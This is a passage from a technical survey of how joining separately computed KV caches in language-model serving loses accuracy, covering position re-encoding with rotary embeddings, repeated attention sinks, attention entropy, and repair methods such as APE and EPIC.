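This is the share of the documents' benefit that is lost. Zhang and colleagues don't report $S_{\text{none}}$ for question answering. If it were 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, the fall from 60.25% to 41.75% would be a loss of 61% of the documents' benefit, about twice the 31% relative drop in the raw score.

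Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, measured all three scores for five models. Full prefill and the joined cache always contained the same text, in 2 to 43 pieces, and the stored keys were at the right positions. The score was F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference. The table gives $L$ for questions about scientific papers, questions about other single documents, and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles:

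| Model | Scientific papers | Other single documents | Several articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 60% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35% | 42% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32% | 29% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 59% |

For Qwen3-8B, reading the articles with full prefill added 0.338 to the F1 score, while reading them from a joined cache added about 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, kept two-fifths of the benefit with a joined cache. Larger Qwen3 models did better on single documents but did not improve steadily with size on questions about several articles.

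Peng and colleagues excluded answers from memory differently, by keeping only questions that a model got wrong without documents and right with full prefill. They then counted how many it still got right with a joined cache. The losses ranged from 19% to 100% across three models and four datasets. This selection slightly biases the comparison against the joined cache. Full prefill scores 100% by construction, so a question the model could easily have answered either way can count against the joined cache but never in its favour. This bias is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a loss near 100%.

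### Why the losses range from slight to total

The number of pieces matters outside the 2024 sweep too. In a supplementary test by Shi and colleagues, several agents each read part of the source material and wrote a report, and Qwen3-8B answered questions from the reports' caches. The share of the reports' benefit that was lost rose with the number of agents, reaching 76% with all of them (95% interval 46% to 119%). A loss above 100% would mean that the reports did more harm than good.

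Studies also differ in what they put before each piece. Zhang and colleagues, in their basic sweep, encoded each piece with nothing before it, as did Shi and colleagues. In the *APE* experiments, encoding all the pieces after a common opening was alone enough to raise accuracy on school mathematics from 38.25% to 50.42%, averaged over four models. But Peng and colleagues still found losses of up to 100% when they encoded every document after the same instructions.

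Position handling alone can cause severe failures. In a test by Shi and colleagues that involved no concatenation, one Qwen3-8B agent wrote a note and a second agent answered from the note's cache. With uncorrected positions, the second agent scored lower than it did with no documents at all. Correcting the positions raised its score close to that of full prefill. Studies that avoid such errors still assign positions differently. In the 2024 sweep, all the pieces shared one range of positions, whereas Pan and colleagues gave each document its own place in the sequence.

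The content of the other documents can matter as much as their number. Peng and colleagues kept the document containing the answer in place and changed the documents around it. When those were passages from Thoreau's *Walden*, the models failed on between 11% and 92% of the questions they had answered correctly with full prefill. The loss was significantly larger in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset when the surrounding documents were unrelated but of the same kind as the one containing the answer, such as other API descriptions. In open-domain question answering, passages on similar subjects increased the loss further. Search components are designed to return similar passages, so tests with random filler are likely to underestimate the loss in a RAG system.

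Scoring rules treat the same answer very differently. If the reference is a single word and the model includes it in a reply of 20 words, the F1 score is

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{20}\times 1}{\frac{1}{20}+1}\approx 0.10$$

but a rule that looks for the reference anywhere in the reply gives full marks. A joined cache that makes a model wordier would therefore lower F1 even if the model had found the right fact. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues used the lenient rule, accepted replies of up to 200 tokens and still measured a loss of at least 16 points.

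The prompt's effect on the results depends on how answers are scored. Ma and colleagues asked for "a high-quality answer", which invites a full sentence, but the reference answers in the F1 tests are short, so extra words lower the score. A base model has also had less training than a chat model in stopping once it has answered. None of these studies varies only the prompt format, so how much it contributes to the differences is unknown.

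### Missing information or unusable information?

Most of the evidence suggests that a score near zero occurs because the model fails to use the information needed for the answer, not because the joined cache lacks it.

Synthetic recall is the simplest case, because each hidden value is close to the key that identifies it and the model does not need one piece to interpret another. The model still scored zero with 32 pieces. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the question's attention to the two highest-scoring pieces at each layer, recall with 64 pieces rose from 0% to 24.88% without any training, so at least some of the values must already have been available in the cache.

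The experiment with *Walden* supports the same conclusion for realistic documents. On requests that required finding the right API description, Qwen3-8B kept 82% of its correct answers when the other documents were passages from *Walden*, and none when they were descriptions of unrelated APIs. In both cases, Peng and colleagues encoded the target document alone, after the same instructions, so its cache held the same information and only the other documents differed.

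The 2.5 for Qwen3-4B also looks too low to be explained by missing information alone. Pan and colleagues give no score without documents, but 2WikiMultihopQA includes many questions with two possible answers, such as which of two films came out first. A model that ignored the documents and guessed should get some of them right. After training, the same model reached 71.8 with separately encoded documents, so the task depends on attention between documents much less than the 2.5 suggests.

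It is less clear what the failed answers look like. Ma and colleagues found "serious degeneration problems", the usual term for repetitive or incoherent text, in individual cases from their untrained models, but they do not say how common these were. The model's rambling answer in the *CacheBlend* paper's Messi and Ronaldo example is a similar failure.

Many other failures are fluent answers with the wrong name. In open-domain question answering with similar passages, Peng and colleagues found that 40% to 63% of the answers contained a name or number that appeared in another passage but not in the right one. With unrelated passages, the range was 8% to 40%. In one example, Qwen3-8B named the right actress with full prefill but an actress from a similar passage with the joined cache. The count is rough because a rambling answer may also include names from the wrong passage. When the researchers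 replaced the competing names with general descriptions such as "a person", the models recovered only part of the loss.

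## How much of the loss comes from position encodings?

A document that a model processes alone starts at position 1, but in a full prompt it might start at position 5,000. If a server joins caches without adjusting for this, the stored keys carry the wrong positions. Unlike the missing attention between documents, this mismatch can be corrected exactly with little compute.

### Rotary encoding and how to move a key

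Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, let $R(\alpha)$ be a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, and let $\theta$ be the angle per position. The score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is then proportional to

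$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}R(n\theta)\,k=q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on where in the prompt they are. Each pair has its own angle, commonly $\theta_i=10000^{-2i/d_k}$ for $i=0,1,2,\dots$ With keys of 128 numbers, the first pair turns by 57 degrees per token, and the last needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Values are not rotated.

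A cached key from local position $j$ is $R(j\theta)k$. If $\Delta$ tokens come before the document in the new prompt, the server rotates the key by $\Delta$ more steps:

$$R(\Delta\theta)\,R(j\theta)\,k=R\big((\Delta+j)\theta\big)\,k$$

Position re-encoding rotates a cached key from its local position to its position in the concatenated sequence. In the example of Ada and the Po, *Turin* has local position 1 in Document 2 but belongs at position 6, because Document 1 has five tokens. Suppose a pair of coordinates turns by 10 degrees per position, and the unrotated key of *Turin* and the unrotated query of *river* are both $(1,0)$. The query, at position 12, becomes $(-0.5, 0.866)$. The cached key is $(0.985, 0.174)$, so the score is $-0.34$, as if the two words were 11 positions apart. Rotating the key by another 50 degrees gives $(0.5, 0.866)$ and a score of 0.5, the correct value for a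 distance of 6.

The rotated cache is exactly what the model would have computed for the document alone at its new position. *Po* is four positions after *Turin* in both places, so its attention to *Turin* is the same in the first layer. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors, and the same holds for every later layer. All the values are identical, and the keys differ only by the rotation. As Yan, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in *QCFuse*, remapping positions "fixes placement, not context", so the document's cache still contains no information from the documents before it.

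The argument requires the document to move as a whole. If the model encoded it after shared instructions, moving it changes its distance from them, and rotating the keys cannot correct the attention already computed at the old distance. This is the position term that Peng and colleagues measured. The encoding must also be a pure rotation. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for extending context windows, notes that a scaling factor that varied with position would break the correction. Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, so position affects keys and values throughout the model and a rotation cannot remove it.

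Other systems, like *LazyAttention*, store keys without rotation. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) rotates the keys when loading them for a request, and *MiniPIC* (2026) rotates them inside the attention computation.

### Where to put the documents

Keys can be moved to any position, so a designer has to decide where to put each document. For example, a prompt might contain a 100-token document, then a 500-token document, then the question.

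Parallel Context Windows starts both documents at position 1 and the question at 501. According to Ratner and colleagues, this signals to the model that every window is equally close. That is exactly true only if the windows have equal lengths, as they roughly did for worked examples. Here the short document ends 401 positions before the question. Swapping the two documents would leave every attention score unchanged, so the model has no positional information about their order.

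Zhang and colleagues instead stretch the short document over the full 500 positions, which works because a rotation can use fractional positions. The two documents then end together, but neighbouring tokens in the short one are about five positions apart. *Superposition Prompting* (2024) fits both documents to the harmonic mean of their lengths, about 167 positions here, so the long document is squeezed. Zhang and colleagues preferred their own version after preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. Stretching is awkward for stored caches because the amount of stretching depends on which other documents the search returns. Spreading out the stored keys afterwards would only approximate it, because the tokens attended to one another at their ordinary distances when the model computed the cache.

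Block-Attention keeps the order of the prompt, so our two documents take positions 1 to 100 and 101 to 600, and the question starts at 601. Prompt Cache also puts texts in sequence, but a schema written in advance fixes their positions. A module in the schema can contain placeholders of a fixed maximum length, and alternatives, such as English and Chinese versions of a document, can share a starting position. If the schema had a 400-token module between our two documents, the second would start at 501 even in a request that left the module out. This works for a few dozen recurring texts, but a search engine's whole collection would need far more positions than any model has.

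Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CacheFocus*, combine sequential and shared positions. If the model has $L$ positions and each document takes $l$ of them, $L/l$ documents fit in sequence. For $k$ documents, the system makes

$$\left\lceil\frac{k}{L/l}\right\rceil$$

groups, places the documents within each group in sequence, and gives all groups the same range. Llama-2, a model from 2023 with about 4,000 positions, has room for 20 documents of 200 tokens. Forty documents would form two groups, with each position used twice. *CacheFocus* also discards documents that receive little attention and moves the remaining ones to fill the gaps, in one version with the most-attended documents nearest the question.

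| Layout | Order of documents | Distance from the question | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions | Lost | Equal, except that short documents end further away | Almost a full window per document |
| Stretched | Lost | Equal at both ends | Almost a full window per document |
| In sequence | Kept | Greater for earlier documents | One window in all |
| Schema with placeholders | Fixed in advance | Includes gaps for unused text | One window, including unused text |
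| Groups | Kept within a group | Same range in every group | Several windows |

The last column mattered most in 2022, when context windows were short. Lee and colleagues needed only one group for Qwen2-7B, a 2024 model with 32,000 positions.

### Shared or sequential positions

Lee and colleagues compared the layouts on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and keeping every document. Until the text exceeded the model's 4,000 positions, giving each document its own positions worked much better than giving them all the same positions, and about as well as full prefill. Beyond that limit, grouping preserved most of the advantage.

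*TurboRAG* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a second comparison, using Qwen2-7B before and after training it on separately encoded documents. RGB is a benchmark with five retrieved documents per question, some of them irrelevant. The LongBench row averages four question-answering datasets with about 12,000 tokens of context.

| Test | Full prefill | Shared positions | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
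| RGB, English, before training | 98.2 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| RGB, Chinese, before training | 95.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| RGB, English, after training | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| RGB, Chinese, after training | 95.3 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| LongBench, after training | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.3 |

Before training, sequential positions recovered about a third of the loss in English and a seventh in Chinese. They helped most when four of the five English documents were irrelevant, where the score was 85.7% with them, 75.0% without them and 94.3% with full prefill. After training, the two position layouts scored nearly the same on RGB but differed by 4.5 points on LongBench, mostly because of HotpotQA (45.3 against 35.8).

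These results are weaker evidence against the Parallel Context Windows layout than they appear. Lu and colleagues left the question at its full-sequence position, so with 12,000 tokens of context, every document was near position 0 and the question was some 12,000 positions later. Their layout therefore made the documents share positions and also put them all unusually far from the question. Ratner and colleagues would have put the question right after the longest document.

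Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow KV*, tested both versions on Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, but for a narrower purpose. They recompute the 15% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the question, and varied the layout only while choosing those tokens. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Layout while choosing tokens | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA |
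|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, question right after | 0.446 | 0.287 | 0.553 | 0.148 |
| Shared, question at its full position | 0.472 | 0.307 | 0.565 | 0.211 |
| In sequence | 0.502 | 0.339 | 0.595 | 0.229 |

The sequential layout led to the best choice of tokens on all four datasets. Moving the question away from the shared documents also helped on all four, so being close to every document was no advantage here. The experiment shows that the question's attention picks out useful tokens better with sequential positions, but it does not measure how well the model would answer from an unrepaired cache in each layout.

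Teng and colleagues also tried moving the documents and the question to the end of the position range. They attribute the lower scores partly to the "frequency" of that region. But with rotary encoding, shifting every position by the same amount leaves every attention score unchanged. Any difference from the first row of the table more likely comes from how documents of unequal length line up with the question.

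Training can compensate for most of a poor position layout. Ma and colleagues trained one version of their Block-Attention model without position re-encoding. Compared with the version that had it, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 72.3% to 69.9% on HotpotQA, from 60.4% to 59.2% on Natural Questions, and from 75.1% to 74.4% on TriviaQA. The average drop was 1.9 points, and the model occasionally produced degenerate text. Accuracy fell most on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining passages. This might mean that positions help a model relate documents to each other, but the paper reports only one such model and no error bars.

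The Prompt Cache baseline in the same paper gives a rough estimate for the untrained model. It scored 7 points lower than a joined cache with re-encoded positions. If Ma and colleagues are right that positions caused this gap, positions account for about a quarter of the baseline's 29-point loss.

### Does equal distance prevent neglect of the middle?

The best argument for shared positions is that full prefill treats documents unequally. Models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, so a relevant document can help less because of its rank in the search results. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) measured a related effect by ranking documents by the attention they received in a single sequence. The researchers shuffled the documents for 80 queries from each of two collections and compared the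 rankings before and after. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.285. Subtracting an estimate of the attention that documents get regardless of relevance roughly doubled τ but left it far from 1.

Peng and colleagues found that when caches are joined in sequence, the last document usually receives the most attention, so document order still matters. Sharing positions across documents removes this dependence completely, because the calculation is the same for every order. But this helps only if the model can still find the relevant document, and shared positions spread the question's attention over the ends of many documents.

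It is also unclear how much a document's distance from the question matters once the cache has been partly repaired. Teng and colleagues moved the documents with the most high-attention tokens closer to the question. With the text split into passages, this raised seven scores and lowered five across three models and four datasets, and the average barely changed.

Giving all the documents the same positions does more harm when their order matters. Retrieved encyclopedia articles have no natural order, so little is lost. Conversation turns and novel chapters do have one, and a question about what happened next may be unanswerable without it. In their 2024 sweep, Zhang and colleagues cut continuous texts into pieces and gave all the pieces the same positions, so the language-modelling losses they found partly reflect the missing order. Writing a number in each document's text would restore the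 order, but a cache that includes the number can then be used only at that place in the list.

On current evidence, sequential positions are the better default when the text fits in the model's window. They did better in the direct comparisons, but the cleanest of these used a 2023 model, and nobody has repeated it on a recent model with an unrepaired cache.

### What remains when the positions are right

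Position errors can do severe damage, but most of the loss remains when they are removed. In *RelaxKV*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded each 512-token piece at its final position in the prompt, without attending to the other pieces. Every key therefore had the correct rotation, but the average score on seven LongBench tasks still fell from 55.7 to 27.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.8 to 30.8 for Qwen3-14B. Two other models lost 50% and 63% of their full-prefill scores.

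The reverse test keeps the context and changes only the position. In *Kamera*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a series of video segments in one sequence, dropped the oldest, and shifted the rest to earlier positions by rotating their keys. The cache entries for the remaining segments still reflected all the segments before them, including the dropped one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and those from processing the shortened sequence afresh was only 0.015 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.023 for Kimi-VL. It was 0.113 for Qwen3-VL, a gap they attribute to that model's greater sensitivity to the dropped segment.

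They also compared segments cached alone with segments cached with an earlier segment in context. In Kimi-VL, the relative difference grew from 0.08 in the lower layers to 0.49 in the upper ones, and almost all of it came from the missing context. The full difference remained when they replaced the earlier segment with neutral filler, which preserved the position but not the context.

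## How much comes from repeated attention sinks?

Even with the positions corrected, a joined cache differs from full prefill because the documents have not attended to one another and each has its own first token. Models process the first token of an input differently from the rest, so having several first tokens could hurt performance even when each document can be understood without the others.

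A head's attention weights must add up to one even when none of the tokens it can see is useful. Trained models put much of the spare weight on the first token, which every later token can see. This token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. The model relies on this token even though it carries little content. If a server drops the first few tokens from a long cache, predictions collapse, but keeping just four of them prevents this.

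### One sink per document

In full prefill, usually only the beginning of the whole prompt acts as a sink. Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026), in *Irminsul*, placed chunks at various positions and measured the share of attention within each chunk that went to its first 32 tokens. With grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, the share was 25.1% for chunks starting at position 32 and 24.0% for chunks starting beyond position 1,024. With latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form, it was 25.8% and 23.0%. In these two designs, a chunk's opening therefore gets almost no extra attention once a little text comes before it. The first 32 tokens of the whole sequence still received roughly 40% to 60% of the attention from chunks as far away as position 3,584. In the older multi-head design, where every head has its own keys, chunk openings received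 58.9% at position 32, and the excess lasted until about position 384.

When documents are encoded separately, the first token of each one gets the key of an attention sink, and rotating that key to a later position doesn't make it an ordinary key. A cache joined from ten documents therefore has ten sinks. *EPIC* shows this in one head of Llama-3.1-8B. For a cache joined from four pieces, the head's attention map has a bright line at the start of each piece and little attention on the answer, which is at the end of the third. *CacheClip* (2025) reports repeated sinks across model sizes and ways of splitting the text.

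Suppose a question token gives the relevant token an exponentiated score of 8 and a sink a score of 20, and all other scores are negligible. The relevant token gets $8/28$, or 29%, of the attention. With ten documents and a sink of 20 in each, it gets $8/208$, or about 4%. If the sinks' values are close to zero, the head still adds the right information to the question token's vector, but at about a seventh of the strength. The sinks also make the documents' shares of attention more equal. The relevant document gets 13% and each of the others gets 10%, although the others contain nothing useful.

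The dilution should be worst in prompts with hundreds of documents, and joined caches do fail there. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, after some ordinary fine-tuning, on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. With 4,000 tokens, mostly in about eight pieces, the unrepaired cache scored 71.6 against 94.8 for full prefill. With 124,000 tokens in at least 240 pieces, it scored 1.9 against 80.2. Sinks may not be the only reason, since more attention between documents is also missing. The setup also put two separator tokens with all-zero keys and values between pieces, and these may draw attention too.

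### Attention entropy

Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the question's attention spreads. For attention weights $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Attention entropy is zero if one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. In the example above, the entropy rises from 0.60 with one sink to 2.38 with ten.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention entropy at the question tokens, averaged over all layers and heads, was much higher with joined caches than with full prefill. The correlation between entropy and language modelling performance was about 0.95, and the pattern was similar on other tasks.

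Zhang and colleagues examined the scores that enter the softmax to find out why the entropy was high. With joined caches, the scores were smaller in absolute value and the keys were shorter. Keys tend to lengthen along the sequence in full prefill, but with separate encoding each document starts again from short ones. These findings only partly explain the high entropy, because attention becomes flatter when the differences between scores shrink, and smaller absolute values don't guarantee that. The first tokens also have by far the shortest keys but attract the most attention, so the direction of those keys must matter more than their length. The researchers did not find out why the lengths differ.

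The 0.95 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because entropy and loss both rise as the text is cut into more pieces, and anything else that grows with the number of pieces would also correlate with the loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to lower the entropy directly, in two ways.

One approach gave all the documents a short shared prefix. The model encodes the prefix once, then encodes each document as a continuation of it. The joined cache contains one copy of the prefix, followed by the documents. No document token is the first in its sequence, so the prefix provides the only sink. The prefix was an instruction such as "Given the following contexts, answer the final question accordingly", but line breaks also worked, which suggests that the prefix's main function is to absorb attention.

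The other method, selective attention, keeps only the best-scoring documents. For each document, the system adds up the five highest attention weights that its tokens receive. It keeps the top $K$ documents, sets the attention to the others to zero and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Except in language modelling, Zhang and colleagues pooled the scores over heads and question tokens, so that every head in a layer used the same documents. The table shows the results for 8,000 tokens in 64 pieces, with the unrepaired cache and full prefill for comparison:

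| Pieces kept | Classification (%) | Question answering (%) | Synthetic recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 10.80 | 33.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 28.60 | 44.50 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 36.00 | 48.75 | 14.69 |
| 2 | 33.00 | 48.50 | 24.88 |
| 1 | 26.00 | 45.75 | 21.56 |
| Full prefill | 66.00 | 60.25 | 99.50 |

Selection and the shared opening both lowered the entropy and improved performance, especially with many pieces. Selection helped more with question answering and recall, where the answer is in one or two places. The shared opening helped more with classification, where a model may need labelled examples from many pieces. Combining them worked well overall. The trends were similar when the pieces had sequential positions instead of shared ones, so the high entropy isn't just a result of placing every piece close to the question.

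The best scope for the selection also depended on the task. Question answering did best, at 49.5%, when the system pooled scores over all the layers and chose one set of documents for the whole model. Recall did better when the system chose a separate set for each layer, reaching 24.88% compared with 17.31% for a single set.

### How far this gets towards a cause

These experiments show that changing where attention goes can recover part of the loss without training the model. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show that entropy itself is the cause, because each method also changes something else. Selection removes the text of competing documents as well as their sinks. A shared opening changes the cached keys and values of every document token, since they now attend to the prefix.

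Some results also count against entropy as a full explanation. Low entropy helps only if the attention is on the right document. With selection, entropy sometimes fell below its full-prefill level, yet recall with 64 pieces never exceeded a quarter of the full-prefill score. Keeping one piece should concentrate attention more than keeping two, but it scored worse on all three tasks.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys in the joined cache with those from full prefill and kept the separately computed values. This should correct most of the misdirected attention, including the sinks. It did better than the two methods above on language modelling, but not always on the other tasks. So either the separately computed values also hurt performance, or combining them with keys from full prefill does. The second explanation is plausible, because taking only the values from full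 prefill gave meaningless results.

### APE's three corrections

Yang and colleagues combined a shared opening with two adjustments to the attention formula. Their method, APE, needs no training, and the question still reads every document. Let $P$ be the shared prefix, $D$ all the document tokens and $Q$ the question and answer tokens so far. With $s_j$ again for the score of token $j$, a head produces

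$$\frac{\sum_{j\in P}e^{s_j}v_j+Z_T^{\,S-1}\sum_{j\in D}e^{s_j/T}v_j+\sum_{j\in Q}e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{j\in P}e^{s_j}+Z_T^{\,S}+\sum_{j\in Q}e^{s_j}},\qquad Z_T=\sum_{j\in D}e^{s_j/T}$$

The temperature $T$ and the scaling factor $S$ are both below 1; setting both to 1 gives ordinary attention. Dividing the scores by $T$ increases the differences between them, so attention within the documents concentrates on the best-scoring tokens. This counters the spread of attention when the ends of all the documents are equally close to the question. But it also changes how much attention the documents get as a whole, compared with the prefix and the question. The factor $S$ corrects for that by shrinking the logarithm of the documents' summed scores, without changing the balance among document tokens.

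For example, suppose the prefix has a total exponentiated score of 20, the relevant token has 8, and 100 other document tokens have 1 each, ignoring the question's own tokens. The documents get 84% of the attention, and the relevant token gets 6%. Setting $T=0.5$ squares every document token's exponentiated score, so the 8 becomes 64 and the ones stay the same. The documents' share rises to 89%, and the relevant token's to 35%. Setting $S=0.9$ as well lowers the documents' share to 83% and the relevant token's to 32%.

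The same arithmetic shows why the shared prefix has to come first. If the ten documents still had their own sinks, $T=0.5$ would raise each sink's unnormalized weight from 20 to 400, and the relevant token's share would fall from 4% to below 2%. APE avoids this by moving the sink into the prefix, where the temperature does not apply.

Yang and colleagues added the corrections one at a time on three tasks with separately encoded worked examples. The scores are averages over four models from 2024:

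| Corrections | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Multiple choice (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.25% | 67.99% | 63.09% |
| Shared prefix | 50.42% | 70.76% | 63.70% |
| Prefix and temperature | 51.15% | 71.03% | 64.49% |
| All three | 53.62% | 72.64% | 66.62% |

The prefix accounts for 79% of the total gain in mathematics and 60% in trivia, but only 17% in multiple choice. Repeated sinks seem to do much more harm in some tasks than in others. The temperature adds little without the scaling factor. With all three corrections, APE kept 93% of the full-prefill score on these tasks, and the remaining gap was largest in mathematics.

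The cleanest test with retrieved documents used ChatRAG-Bench, a collection of question-answering tasks based on conversations. Yang and colleagues gave APE and full prefill the same passages, at most five per question. APE kept 97% to 98% of the full-prefill score with each of three search components. The loss grew with the quality of the search, from 0.51 points with the weakest component to 1.14 with the strongest, as expected if better passages contribute more to the score. But the researchers give no score on this benchmark without documents or with an uncorrected joined cache, which might have done nearly as well as APE with so few passages.

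APE's advantage over full prefill on LongBench is harder to interpret, because APE usually had far more text. Comparing APE with the uncorrected joined caches in the same experiments is fairer, since both had the same long passages. APE scored 2.9 to 4.4 points higher than those caches, depending on the model. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, APE and full prefill had the same inputs, which contained hundreds of texts and up to 128,000 tokens in total. On the four retrieval tasks, APE averaged 17.2 and full prefill 17.1. Both scores are low, so their similarity may partly reflect how badly the model handled such inputs with either method.

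APE also needs tuning. The researchers chose the prefix length, $T$ and $S$ on a small validation set, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to $T$ and $S$. A server whose requests vary in the number and length of documents would have no single best setting.

### Removing the sinks from the cache

*EPIC* weakens the sinks in the stored cache without changing the attention formula. Its method, LegoLink, recomputes the first $k$ tokens of every document except the first, letting them attend to all the text before them. Those tokens are then no longer at the start of a sequence and lose most of the attention they attracted. Recomputing two tokens per document recovered most of the accuracy, and recomputing more brought diminishing returns. The choice of tokens matters more than their number. CacheBlend, which picks tokens by their KV deviation, did much worse when it recomputed only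 1% or 5% of the text, about as much as most LegoLink settings recompute.

A variant that recomputes nothing puts four dummy tokens, such as the marker that opens every text, in front of each document before encoding it. These tokens serve as sinks during encoding, and the server then discards their keys and values to keep them out of the joined cache. The bright lines in the middle of the attention map disappear, and *EPIC* reports that this variant preserves accuracy well. But some of its answers were too long; in one case the model gave the right company name and then continued with unrelated text, which lowers a score based on word overlap.

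Both versions appear in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the loss comes from sinks. The figures are the percentage of the documents' benefit that remains:

| Repair | Scientific papers, five models | Other single documents, five models | Several articles, five models | Several articles, Qwen3-8B | Several articles, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
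| Positions only | 63.0 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 40.9 |
| Dummy tokens, discarded | 71.8 | 64.2 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| First two tokens recomputed | 80.2 | 73.2 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 39.4 |
| APE | 60.5 | 70.2 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |

On average, the dummy tokens recover 20% to 24% of the loss that remains after positions are corrected, and recomputing two tokens per document recovers 32% to 46%. The dummy tokens isolate the effect of sinks better, because recomputed tokens attend to earlier documents and could pass on some of their content. But two tokens per document can carry little content, and the dummy tokens may fix the sinks less completely than recomputation does. A reasonable estimate is therefore that repeated sinks cause between a fifth and nearly half of the remaining loss in these tests.

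The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. For questions about several articles, discarding the dummy tokens raised Qwen3-8B's benefit from almost nothing to 40%, but barely changed the result for Llama-3.1-8B. On single documents other than scientific papers, it raised Llama's result from 64.8% to 77.5%. APE helped all five models on questions about several articles, but on scientific papers it did slightly worse on average than correcting the positions alone.

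Removing sinks also leaves other errors in the cache. Tachibana and colleagues compared first-layer keys with those from full prefill and found large deviations far from the start of a document, which *EPIC*'s method doesn't correct.

### Sinks that stay but do less harm

In *KV Packet*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrap each document in trained vectors, eight before it and eight after, and leave the model unchanged. They averaged the question's attention over all layers and over 50 examples per dataset. With an ordinary joined cache, attention spiked at the start of every document. With the trained wrappers, every document still had a sink, but the spikes moved to the wrapper tokens and attention over the document text became smooth.

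Chen and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that the damage comes mostly from the boundaries between documents. The wrappers do recover most of the loss on HotpotQA. But the plots show that the wrappers still receive more attention than the document tokens, so the repeated sinks have moved rather than disappeared. Dilution, as in the example with ten sinks, therefore can't be the only problem. The sinks' value vectors may matter too. An ordinary first token's value adds something to the question token's vector, and ten such contributions could push that vector into a state that was rare in training. Training can give the wrapper tokens values that are harmless or even helpful. If they help, the recovery with trained wrappers overstates the share of the loss that is due to sinks.

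The type of token mattered a lot in a control experiment by Chen and colleagues. When they replaced the trained vectors with repeated copies of the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score on HotpotQA was 0.00, compared with 0.24 without wrappers. The score was 0.24 with line breaks and 0.32 with double line breaks. *EPIC* puts the same kind of opening marker before each document and reports good results, but it discards the markers' keys and values before joining the caches. The setups differ in other ways, including the copies that Chen and colleagues put after each document. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if a sink does harm only when it remains in the joined cache, and not while the model encodes a document.

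### Would models with weaker sinks lose less?

Some newer models have a gate on the output of each attention head. The gate can shrink the output to almost nothing, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer needs a sink. In the 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all the heads used the same gate value, the first token still received 30.1%.

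A rough calculation suggests that gating could help a great deal. Suppose every document's sink has the same exponentiated score as the single sink in full prefill, and the other scores don't change. With ten documents, the share of attention left for everything else would fall from 53% to 10% in the ungated model, but only from 95% to 66% in the gated one. This is a prediction, because the cited measurements did not involve joined caches, and it depends on gating working as reported. Rizwan and colleagues found no such effect in their pilot, but their models had only about a million parameters, far too few to conclude much about large ones.

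The nearest evidence from joined caches suggests that weak sinks alone don't make a model tolerant of joining. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a shared opening lowered entropy less in Qwen2-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, which they attributed to sinks having less influence in Qwen2-7B. Yet with 8,000 tokens split into 16 pieces, Qwen2-7B lost 40% of its question-answering accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 31%. This is only one pair of models from 2024, and neither is gated.

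Other new designs include layers that don't store keys and values for every token. In Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 of the 93 layers instead summarise the preceding text in a state of fixed size, so they have no separate entries for each document that a server could concatenate. Ma and colleagues found in *Irminsul* that reusing a cache saved 63% to 86% of the energy of prefill in models that use ordinary attention throughout. In three families of mixed models, including an earlier Kimi design, it saved almost no energy, because the serving software reran the fixed-state layers over the whole text for every request.

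## How much comes from documents not having read one another?

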